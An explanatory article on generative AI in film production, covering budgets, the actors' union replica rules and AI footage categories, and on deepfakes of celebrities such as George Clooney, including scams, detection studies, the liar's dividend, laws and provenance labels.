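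Some evidence suggests that audiences value human work. *Filmmakers tout AI's use in Hollywood at the other film festival* (Angelo, 2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 55% of Americans thought that any use of AI makes creative work worse. Some producers already advertise that they don't use it. The 2024 horror film *Heretic* has a credit stating that its makers used no generative AI, and the series *Pluribus* has one stating that humans made it. But what people buy often differs from what they tell pollsters, and nobody knows how much more they would pay to see a film made without AI.

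### Clooney's version

Clooney predicted that people would soon be able to use a phone to make the kind of film that now costs a studio a couple of hundred million dollars. He expected AI to replace a lot of people, including actors, crew members and visual effects supervisors.

Clooney was less sure that AI could replace stars. When Maitlis asked whether he feared being replaced as an actor, he said that some of the work would go, but that AI would have the same problem as every director, "which is how you make a star", TechRadar reported. He had made this point before in Ynetnews' *George Clooney on AI’s threat to Hollywood*, where he said that the better actor is often not the bigger star, and that nobody knows why.

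In that earlier interview, Clooney expected AI to disrupt expensive action franchises first, while smaller films about characters would still depend on human presence. Gyllenhaal worried about those smaller films. They could both be right, because Clooney was talking about what AI can imitate and Gyllenhaal about what financiers will pay for. A drama that needs a human cast may still lose its funding if a cheap superhero film offers a better return.

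### What a 90% cut would require

In the published quotations, neither Gyllenhaal nor Clooney explains where the savings would come from. The table shows an invented budget for a $40 million drama with some visual effects. Real budgets vary widely, especially in how much the stars earn.

| Cost in millions of dollars | Conventional film | Filmed with AI tools | $4 million film |
|---|---|---|---|
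| Script, producers and director | 5 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Main cast | 7 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Extras | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Crew, sets, costumes and locations | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Visual effects, including AI | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Editing, sound and music | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Insurance, legal work and reserves | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 40 | 32.2 | 4 |

In the middle version, the director still films real actors. AI supplies most of the crowds, makes the effects much cheaper, and lets the crew build fewer sets. That saves $7.8 million, or about a fifth of the budget.

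Even if AI did everything else for free, the script, producers, director and main cast would still cost $12 million, three times the target, so better software alone can't cut this budget by 90%. The highest-paid people would also have to accept much less money, or the producer would have to do without them. In the last column, there is no shoot and the cast earns a fourteenth of what it did before.

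A film with more effects and cheaper stars would have more spending to cut, which supports Clooney's guess about action films. But a $40,000 film would leave almost nothing for actors on union terms. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists a $19,846 minimum for a certain type of acting job on one episode of a half-hour series, so two such fees would total $39,692, nearly the whole $40,000.

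### The savings so far

The investor Kevin O'Leary, who has a part in the film *Marty Supreme*, complained that almost every scene had up to 150 extras. He said the director could have spent $35 million instead of $90 million by using AI extras (World of Reel, *LOL Kevin O’Leary Says Marty Supreme Wasted Millions by Hiring Human Extras*, 2025).

Replacing extras could not alone account for O'Leary's $55 million saving. Even if the production had hired 150 extras on each of 60 shooting days, which is a generous assumption, each extra would have had to cost about $6,100 a day. O'Leary himself put the cost of the extras at "millions of dollars", so replacing them might have saved a few million.

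Netflix gave a more specific example in July 2025, when its co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that AI had helped finish a shot of a collapsing building in the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than traditional methods would have. He said the series couldn't have afforded the shot otherwise. If so, AI didn't take that shot away from an effects crew, because it wouldn't have been made without AI. Finishing one shot faster also doesn't necessarily make a whole series cheaper. By the summer of 2026, Sarandos said AI had been used in about 300 Netflix titles that year, but this figure could include anything from cleaning up a background to generating whole scenes.

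*Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film that premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026, shows that a film made with AI can still take a lot of labour. AI models generated every frame, but about 45 people worked on it, including animators from Pixar and DreamWorks and engineers from Google DeepMind, according to The Ankler's *First Look*. Some of their work probably went into developing methods that a later film could reuse. Without a budget figure or a comparable film made by hand, it is impossible to say whether AI saved any money.

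### Directors who want the tools

On the day of the symposium, Angelo reported from a rival event in Venice, the Reply AI Film Festival. One of its finalists, the British film-maker Mike Bennion, said a Hollywood production had run short of money and asked him whether AI could fill the gap more cheaply. He wouldn't name the film, and complained that many people in the industry use AI but won't admit it.

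Bennion also said that he wouldn't be a film-maker without AI. This is the best argument against treating cheap films only as a threat. A beginner who could never have raised $10 million loses nothing when financiers stop offering it. But the same festival received more than 3,000 AI-generated submissions and chose ten. Cheap tools let many more people make films, and they must all compete for an audience.

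Established directors have other reasons to use AI. Catherine Hardwicke, who directed *Twilight* and sat on the rival festival's jury, said that many directors already use AI for backdrops and planning shots. Steven Soderbergh has said he would use "a lot of AI" in a film he hopes to make about the Spanish-American War. Darren Aronofsky, the director of *Black Swan*, argued in Vanity Fair's *The Elephant in the Room* (2025) that film-makers can either fear and fight the technology or find out how to tell different types of stories with it.

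Natasha Lyonne, the actress who co-founded the AI studio Asteria, is directing a film that combines AI-generated and traditional material but reportedly has no AI actors. Fortune (2025) reported that she compared learning the tools to learning any other craft that takes years to master. If she is right, good AI films will still need skilled people, who will have to be paid.

Several of these people have a stake in the technology. Aronofsky founded an AI studio, Primordial Soup, and Bennion makes his living from AI films. But they have also used the tools far more than most of their critics. They are mostly defending uses like those in the middle column of the table, where a director still makes the decisions and often still films actors. A reader can agree with them and still share Gyllenhaal's fear of what a financier would do with the uses in the last column.

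### Separating AI from other causes of job losses

The symposium's warnings about jobs ranged from art departments to visual effects, and such worries are common in the industry. The Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences* reports that 91 creative workers and technologists described creative work as increasingly precarious at workshops in early 2025. This is evidence of worry, but it doesn't measure how many people have lost work.

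A drop in total film employment wouldn't show that AI had eliminated jobs either, because Hollywood already had other problems. Strikes by writers and actors stopped much of American production for months in 2023. Angelo also blames competition from streaming and soaring production costs for the industry's slump. Productions that move abroad reduce American employment too, even if they hire as many people as before.

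A better test would separate the number of productions from the number of jobs on each. If a region went from 100 productions with 200 jobs each to 80 productions with 190 jobs each, it would lose 4,800 of its 20,000 jobs. It would lose 4,000 of these because there were 20 fewer productions, and 800 because each remaining production employed ten fewer people. Jobs lost to AI tools that replace crew would mainly be among the 800.

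Even this could mislead, because if financiers cancel conventional films in favor of cheaper AI films, as Gyllenhaal fears, the losses would appear among the 4,000. Researchers could also compare occupations. If AI is responsible, jobs for effects artists and extras should fall faster than jobs for drivers and caterers on the same productions. If all these jobs fall together, a shortage of productions is the more likely cause, although a shift to films with no shoot would look similar.

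### The request for actors' likenesses

Gyllenhaal said someone had suggested that she ask actors who trust her for their likenesses. CP24 took this as a sign of how AI companies are trying to license actors' images, but her account doesn't quite support that. She didn't say the person worked for an AI company, and she said the person had asked "theoretically", which sounds more like an idea than an offer.

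If Clooney is right that AI can't create a star, a producer who wants a cheap film with a famous face has to get the face from someone who is already famous. Many actors would refuse a technology company but might agree if a director they loved asked them, which made Gyllenhaal's friendships with actors worth money.

Gyllenhaal rejected the idea as a "completely and absolutely different paradigm" from how she works. With only a likeness, she would have no actor on set to react to. The idea also misuses the actors' trust, because trusting her to help them act well is no reason to let her use their likenesses in a film they don't act in.

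She objected to becoming the person who asks actors to license their likenesses, but she didn't say that licensing is always wrong. An actor who is ill, or who wants to appear in more films than they have time for, might reasonably accept such an offer.

### The actors' union contract

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, has a four-year main contract with the large studios that took effect on 1 July 2026. Members approved it with 91.42% of the vote, on a turnout of only 19.25%, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

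It builds on rules that the union won in 2023 after its strike. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that before using an actor's replica in new scenes, a producer must give a reasonably specific description of the use and get the actor's consent. The actor has to sign or initial the consent clause separately from the rest of the contract. Consent covers one project, with a narrow exception for planned series, such as trilogies, in which the actor also works. An actor therefore couldn't give even a trusted director a blanket licence under these rules.

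An actor's pay for a replica depends on where the replica came from. If the producer made it for a film in which the actor also works, the producer estimates how many days the actor would have needed for the replica's scenes and pays for those days, unless the actor's existing fee already covers them. An actress who earns $5,000 a day would get $20,000 for scenes that would have taken her four days. The production may save on crew and locations, but it usually doesn't save on the actress's pay.

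The union treats a replica differently if it comes from outside the film, such as one the actor owns and licenses out. This is close to what Gyllenhaal's acquaintance suggested. Under the 2023 rules, producers needed consent for such a replica but could pay any amount the actor would accept. The new contract sets the minimum at the union's rate for a day's acting. It also requires residuals, the payments actors receive as a film continues to earn money, if an actor doing the same work in person would have received them.

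The new contract also closes several gaps in the old rules. Producers can now build a replica from ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and the contract protects these replicas in the same way as those made from scans. Producers must have a business reason to scan an actor. During a strike, producers can't use a replica for work that the actor could have refused. From July 2027, they will also need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language.

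The contract gives actors less protection over AI training. A producer who sells performances to an outside company to train a publicly available AI system must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the deal, including any payment, but the actors can't veto it. Even this rule apparently wouldn't cover a private model made for a single film, such as a model of Monroe's face.

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character who looks human but isn't recognisable as any real person. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, whose publicity in 2025 alarmed many actors. SAG-AFTRA wanted producers to pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer, but the studios rejected this "Tilly Tax", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The studios agreed not to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They must also notify the union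 and bargain with it. The union can ask an arbitrator for damages greater than what a human actor would have earned.

The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", but a producer has to show that a synthetic adds value over both a real actor and a replica of one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, sees this as a major restriction, because synthetics and replicas can do much the same things, but only a replica has an owner who must consent and be paid. He expects the process to take about a month, which would discourage a producer with a tight schedule.

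It is unclear which union contract, if any, covered *Flesh Impact*. Under the main union contract, the producers would probably have needed Johnson's consent to put another face over her performance, since that goes well beyond the minor changes they can make without it. They would also have needed consent from whoever controls Monroe's likeness, or from the union, unless the exception for biographical works applied.

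The union's separate contract for commercials might be relevant to a film that a carmaker paid for. Under that contract, an actor whose replica appears in a commercial earns at least one and a half times the normal session fee, plus fees for the commercial's use, according to ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025). A replica can therefore cost an advertiser more in fees than the actor would.

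### "Human Generative Workflows"

Two weeks before the symposium, on 20 August, the trade publication The Ankler published a statement from a group that had been meeting privately since November 2023. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin of the American Film Institute had organised the meetings. The group argued that Hollywood uses the term "AI" for too many different things, and proposed three categories for AI in finished footage:

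- Utility techniques are tasks that generally have a correct answer, such as removing noise from a picture or a wire from a stunt.
- Human Generative Workflows use generative models, but artists control them in detail and correct the results at each step. The group's example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, whose makers trained models on their own paintings and painted over whatever looked wrong.
- Machine Generative material consists of likenesses, voices, performances or stories that come purely from a machine and substitute for human creative work.

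The AI version of *Flesh Impact* would probably have belonged in the second category. Johnson gave the performance, a small team trained a model for one purpose, and Gyllenhaal judged the results. It was more than a utility technique because there is no reference for how Monroe's face should make Johnson's expressions.

There are two reasons to doubt this classification. First, the group says that Human Generative Workflows aren't a tool for replacing actors, and the AI version would have hidden much of an actress's face. Second, the team may not have had the detailed control that the group requires. It had that control if it could adjust the mouth or eyes in each shot. But if it fed Johnson's footage into a video generator and could only accept or reject the results, the shots would be closer to Machine Generative material, because the group counts images and other inputs as part of a prompt.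 Gyllenhaal hasn't described the process in enough detail to tell.

The category also wouldn't have settled whether she should keep the shots, and it doesn't cover consent, licensing or training data, which the group deliberately left for later discussions.

The group's categories do matter for Gyllenhaal's argument about money, because it links them to copyright. It labels the first two copyrightable and the third not, or probably not. These labels are too simple, because the US Copyright Office guidance that the group quotes requires each case to be decided individually. But the Office does say that, with current tools, prompts alone don't give a person enough control to count as an author. A $40,000 film that one person made mostly by typing prompts might therefore have little protection beyond its script and editing. Other people could legally copy many of its images, which makes it a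 less attractive investment than its low cost suggests.

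## Clooney's warnings about AI fakes, November 2025 to December 2026

The union contract binds the studios that signed it, but it can't stop strangers from making fake videos of actors, which worries George Clooney a lot. He has claimed both that people will believe fake videos and that they will dismiss real ones. Good evidence supports the first claim, but the evidence for the second is thinner and applies more clearly to written reports than to video.

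### From Sora 2 to Venice

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator that could put real people's faces and voices into realistic clips. The Ankler wrote that the film industry's "quiet fascination snapped into open panic".

About six weeks later, Clooney told Variety that Sora 2 had "rattled Hollywood" because the quality was suddenly so much better. Geo News' *George Clooney reacts to his fake AI videos online* (2025) reported the interview on 12 November. He had seen "awful" videos of himself doing and saying things he never had, and thought they were dangerous for his family. Fox News' *Actor George Clooney claims the rise of AI technology is dangerous* quoted him as saying "The genie is out of the bottle," and he wasn't sure what anyone would do about it.

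Later that autumn, while promoting his film *Jay Kelly*, Clooney made most of the remarks he would repeat in Venice the following year. According to Ynetnews, he told reporters that Putin would appear in a video announcing a missile strike on the United States and "we're going to have to decide". He said that actors were trying to protect themselves by "owning your image", and joked that he would rather not be in a tampon commercial 20 years after his death.

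Clooney repeated the joke at the Venice press conference on 2 September 2026 when someone asked how AI might affect him personally, according to ThePrint's *Why George Clooney doesn't want to be in a tampon ad* (2026). But he also said there that the videos bothering him were fake news stories, not films, according to Screen Daily.

Clooney also said that constant doubt about what is true would "poison the well" because people could then dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Balmer (2026), in *Clooney tells Venice festival that AI threatens film and journalism*, reported that Clooney had recently met leading AI developers and doubted that their safeguards would keep up. He thought the developers were working furiously but hadn't seen "any great strides yet".

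At the symposium two days later, Clooney accepted that people would take the AI clips of him with Barack Obama as a joke, then discussed the Putin video.

Clooney changed the viewer in his Putin example from a government that might not be "altogether bright", at the press conference, to "you", at the symposium. A government with satellites that detect missile launches, as the United States has, would be harder to fool because it would look for the missile. Someone watching on a phone can't do that, so the more believable danger is public panic, or a less well-equipped government acting too quickly.

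### Documented fakes of Clooney

Clooney didn't say who made the Obama clips or where he had seen them. Others have documented several fakes of him, the earliest of which predates Sora 2 by two years.

In September 2023 a TikTok account posted a seemingly harmless fake video of Clooney giving life advice in Serbian, mostly about choosing peace over arguments. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show George Clooney Talking About Conflict And Peace* (2023) lists the signs that it was fake. His head moves while his body stays still, which is odd in what looks like a selfie video. His lips move mechanically and don't always match the words, and his teeth blur.

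According to IBTimes UK, an Argentine woman came across a Facebook account that seemed to be Clooney's and to have a verification badge. She then got a message asking whether she had a fan club card. The scammer sent her videos in which Clooney appeared to speak to her, thank her for her support and tell her he loved her. Posing as Clooney, the scammer said he was planning to leave his wife and needed money, and promised to help her find a job. She sent payments for six weeks before she became suspicious and contacted the FBI.

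She probably lost between $13,000 and $15,000. OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonates George Clooney* (2025) gathers about forty news reports of the case, and most give $15,000. Two headlines give only $300, which might be the size of a single payment. Most of the reports seem to retell the same story, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

Besides the videos, the badge and the weeks of affectionate messages made the story believable, and neither of those required AI. No one can know whether she would have paid without the videos, but they seemed to confirm that she was really talking to Clooney.

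A French woman said she had lost far more, about $850,000, to a fake Brad Pitt over more than a year, Fortune reported in January 2025. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, recorded more than a hundred deepfake incidents between November 2025 and January 2026. Impersonation for profit was the largest category, according to PaymentsJournal. In June 2026, ConsumerAffairs included Clooney in a list of celebrities whose identities scammers had exploited.

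The documented case most similar to the clips Clooney described in Venice involves only Obama. In June 2026 someone put an AI-generated voice over a real interview Obama had given to Stephen Colbert. The fake voice said he had barred President Trump from his presidential center because the United States had refused entry to a Somali World Cup referee. Thompson (2026), in *AI-Generated Obama Voiceover Falsely Says He Barred Trump From His Presidential Center*, refuted the claim by checking the original interview, which had aired a month before the referee arrived. This method would not work on a conversation generated entirely by AI, because there would be no original to check.

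Fakes can be made without video. Just over a week before the festival, Media Bias Fact Check's *Did George Clooney criticize Zohran Mamdani's wealth tax?* (2026) listed a made-up remark that began as satire and then circulated as a real quotation.

### How often people mistake AI video for real footage

Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025, the month of Clooney's Variety interview. They made clips of everyday scenes with Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney, and found real footage to match each one. Every participant watched nine AI clips and nine real ones without sound, and said which were which. They got 62.5% right on average, or about 11 out of 18, compared with 9 expected from guessing. Scores ranged from 4 to 18.

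That average hides two kinds of mistake, and Clooney is worried about both. The researchers report two numbers that make it possible to estimate them. The first, d′, measures how well people distinguish the two kinds of clip, and was 0.66. The second, c, measures whether they lean towards one answer, and was 0.024, which is practically no lean. If z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then:

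z(share of AI clips called AI) = d′/2 − c = 0.33 − 0.024 = 0.306

z(share of real clips called AI) = −d′/2 − c = −0.33 − 0.024 = −0.354

These correspond to about 62% and 36%, so a typical participant mistook roughly 38% of the AI clips for real footage and 36% of the real footage for AI.

Before the test, people predicted an average score of 62%, which was almost exactly right, but they overestimated their rank against other people by about 13 percentile points. Those who were overconfident in their individual judgements were also more willing to share the videos with family or friends, though this is only a correlation. Most people weren't keen to share any of the videos, and their average willingness was 2.44 on a scale from 1 to 7.

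A smaller study got similar results. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production, who were right 60% of the time. They recognised 64% of the real clips. For the AI clips, their accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers had made them:

| Type of AI clip | Generator | Correctly called AI |
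|---|---|---|
| A still picture set in motion | LTX Video | 79% |
| Real footage extended beyond its original frame | Wan VACE | 49% |
| Made from a written description | Veo 3 | 43% |

Participants did worse than chance on the Veo 3 clips. But there were only six clips of each type, and designers had picked the best from several attempts. Each type also came from a different company's model, so the table can't show whether written descriptions produce more convincing video or Veo 3 was the best generator.

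Neither study used a famous person speaking to the camera, so they don't show how often a fake Clooney would deceive people. Many viewers know his face and voice well, and might notice a mistake that they would miss in a stranger. They might also be suspicious of an absurd statement, however good the picture was. On the other hand, the participants knew to look for AI, while people scrolling through their phones get no such reminder, and generators have improved since both tests. The real rate of deception could be higher or lower than 38%, but even a very low rate would give Clooney reason to worry. If a million people saw a fake and one in fifty believed it, it would deceive 20,000 people.

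### Detection software

Software sometimes helps identify fakes. Lead Stories ran a still from the Serbian video through Hive Moderation's commercial detector, which gave a 93.5% likelihood that AI had made it. But the video's blurred teeth and frozen body were already visible signs of a fake, and one correct result doesn't establish the detector's accuracy.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) collected fakes and genuine material that circulated online in 2024, including 45 hours of video. Freely available detectors did much worse on this collection than on the older sets that researchers normally use. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. This is probably because detectors learn the flaws of the generators whose output they were trained on, and new generators have different flaws.

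Even an excellent detector would flag many real videos if it were used across a whole social network, because most videos there are real. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform checks 10,000 clips, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real clips. It would catch 95 fakes but also flag 198 of the 9,900 real clips. A platform that deleted every flagged clip would therefore remove about twice as many real videos as fake ones, and anyone who wanted to deny a real video could cite the false flag as evidence. A journalist with time to investigate one suspicious video can still use the detector alongside other evidence.

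### The liar's dividend

Clooney's phrase "poison the well" describes what the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend" several years before Sora 2. Once people know that convincing deepfakes exist, a liar can benefit by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, without having to make a deepfake.

In September 2025 a video showed someone throwing a bag out of an upstairs window of the White House. The White House had already explained it as maintenance work, but President Trump told reporters that the video was probably AI. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI. The bag incident was minor, but a politician could dismiss a recording of a bribe in the same way.

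It is less clear that this works. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake, while others saw an apology or no response. The researchers then measured participants' support for the politician.

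They tested two versions of the denial. One stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and the other blamed political opponents to rally supporters. Both raised support when the evidence was a written report, and worked better than apologising or staying silent. The denials mostly failed when the evidence was a video.

This is a problem for Clooney's second claim, because he was talking mainly about video. The experiments suggest that people who had watched the politician do it on video weren't easily persuaded that it hadn't happened. But the surveys were done before Sora 2, when most people had seen few convincing fakes. Someone who has since believed a fake video and felt foolish afterwards may be much more willing to accept "that's AI" as an excuse. Repeating the experiments with the same videos would help test this.

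The detection studies offer some indirect evidence. Participants in both mistook more than a third of real clips for AI, and in Sarfraz and colleagues' study they mistook about half of the real nature footage. So when someone denies a genuine video, a fair number of viewers might have doubted it anyway. But the researchers asked participants to look for fakes, which makes doubt more likely, and the clips had no news report or witness to support them.

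The averages reported by Sarfraz and colleagues don't support their further conclusion that people have a general bias towards assuming AI. Participants labelled about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the real ones as AI. That is about 46% of all clips, when half were AI. Xue and colleagues found almost no bias either way. People in these tests were bad at telling AI from real, but they hadn't come to distrust everything.

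Suspicion may still change how people watch. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), researchers tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched real and AI clips without faces. Where they looked depended on whether they believed a clip was real, not on whether it was.

Clooney's most serious example in Venice was Holocaust denial, which he feared would "have the same weight in AI as facts", according to The A.V. Club's *George Clooney doesn't trust the government to regulate AI*. People denied the Holocaust long before AI, despite an enormous number of documents, trials and testimonies, but AI could give deniers a new excuse to reject the film footage. This liar's dividend is probably a bigger threat to the record of a recent event with one video and no other witnesses.

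### Clooney on regulation

Despite these fears, Clooney said in Venice that he wasn't sure people would want the government to regulate AI. He joked about Mark Zuckerberg testifying before "a 94-year-old Chuck Grassley" (Grassley was 92) and senators who don't know how to turn on a computer. "These are not the people that you want to entrust the holy grail with," he said.

A few days later he sounded more open to rules. At a film summit in the south of France, he said that AI would be very difficult to stop, but asked whether there were uses "where you can say, this you can't do", according to The Ankler's *George Clooney on AI & Tech's Takeover*. His earlier hope that actors could own their images also depends on government, since that ownership needs a law to protect it and a court to enforce it.

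Legislators have already passed some laws on AI fakes, but those laws mostly don't cover the kind Clooney is most worried about.

The Take It Down Act, which became US law in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law would help Clooney against a sexual deepfake, but not against a fake interview that shows him fully dressed and saying something outrageous.

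The NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would come much closer. It would give everyone, famous or not, a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and let them sue people who make or publish one without permission. Platforms would have to take replicas down after a complaint. The right would last up to 70 years after death if the heirs keep using it. The bill would clearly cover a fake Clooney interview that looked like news. But it has exceptions for news, commentary, satire and parody, so the maker of the Obama clips might well argue that they were a joke, as Clooney himself thought. The bill will expire if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

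The European Union's AI Act instead requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, a rule that took effect in August 2026. A website that published a fake Clooney interview in Europe would have to label it, but wouldn't need his consent under this rule. If the interview was obviously satire, a less prominent disclosure would be enough. Scammers will ignore the rule, and it doesn't apply to people who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons.

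Older laws fill some of the gaps. The Argentine scam was already fraud, but the person behind it was hard to find. If a fake interview damaged Clooney's reputation, he could sue for defamation, though in the United States a public figure has to prove that the publisher knew the material was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a company used his face to sell something, he could rely on the right of publicity and rules against false endorsement.

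Under those rules, the tampon commercial, twenty years after Clooney's death, would be well within the time limits in both California and New York. But Monroe's estate lost over where her legal home was, and Clooney has homes in several countries. It would help if his lawyers settled which one is his legal home while he is alive.

Clooney could probably stop a fake advertisement, and could force platforms to remove a fake sex video. A fake political interview that isn't selling anything, the kind he keeps describing, is much harder to deal with under American law. The Putin video is harder still, because Putin is unlikely to sue and a court case would take months, while the danger might last an hour.

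### Provenance labels

Labels could work faster than lawsuits because they come with the video. Companies use several kinds. A visible watermark is a logo or line of text on the picture. An invisible watermark is a pattern in the picture that software can detect but people can't see. Veo 3 puts one of these, Google's SynthID, in its videos. Provenance metadata is a signed record attached to the file that can state which camera or program made the file and how it was edited afterward.

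Clooney has said that people can remove watermarks, and he is clearly right about visible ones. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the watermarks from Veo 3.1 clips by cropping the picture. Metadata is also easy to lose, because many platforms strip it from uploaded files, and filming a screen with a phone doesn't copy it. Invisible watermarks survive more of these changes, but a determined person can damage them, and each company's checking tool usually finds only that company's watermark.

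A bigger limit is that nobody can make every generator add a label. Models such as Wan are free to download, and users can switch off any label the developer included. Viewers who get used to labels may assume that a video without one is real, which would help a forger who removed it.

Labels on genuine footage are more promising for Clooney's second problem. If a news camera signs its recordings, a broadcaster can show that a clip came from that camera and that nobody has changed it since. A politician who calls it a deepfake then has to explain the signature. This won't help with most videos that ordinary people film, at least until phones sign them routinely. It would be unfortunate if people began to treat every unsigned video as fake, since much of the best evidence of wrongdoing comes from bystanders.

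### A face that can deceive people and still fail a director

Clooney can be right to fear AI video even though it couldn't give Gyllenhaal a usable Monroe. TechRadar found it "perhaps reassuring" that a fake clip can mislead people but can't deliver the emotional depth a director wants, though that is limited reassurance.

A fake news clip has advantages that would not have helped Gyllenhaal on a cinema screen. Viewers want to know what happened, so if Putin appears to announce a missile strike, they will think about the missiles and not about whether his eyes convey believable thoughts and feelings. Politicians often read statements stiffly, so a slightly lifeless face may not look wrong. The clip can also be short, blurry and small, and the forger can add a false news logo.

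She could also compare the AI face with Johnson's own. People who see a fake Clooney interview have no real version to compare it with, because the interview never took place.

A forger can also tolerate many more failures than a filmmaker. Suppose a tool produces a good result nine times out of ten. Someone who needs one convincing clip can throw away the bad attempts and post a good one. If a film needs ten good shots, the probability that they all work the first time is 0.9^10, or about 35%. A director can redo the bad shots, but that won't fix a weakness that appears in every shot, such as a loss of expression, which may not matter in the forger's clip.

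A scammer also needs to convince a smaller share of viewers than a filmmaker does. Someone who sends fake videos to thousands of people can make money even if only one person believes them. Gyllenhaal, who was the first to find her Monroe lifeless, couldn't ignore viewers who had that reaction.

Better software could eventually remove Gyllenhaal's objection, but it would probably also make the fakes Clooney warns about harder to spot, so her failed trial is no reason to worry less about deception. The detection studies don't show that AI can act, because nobody asked participants whether the clips had moved them.
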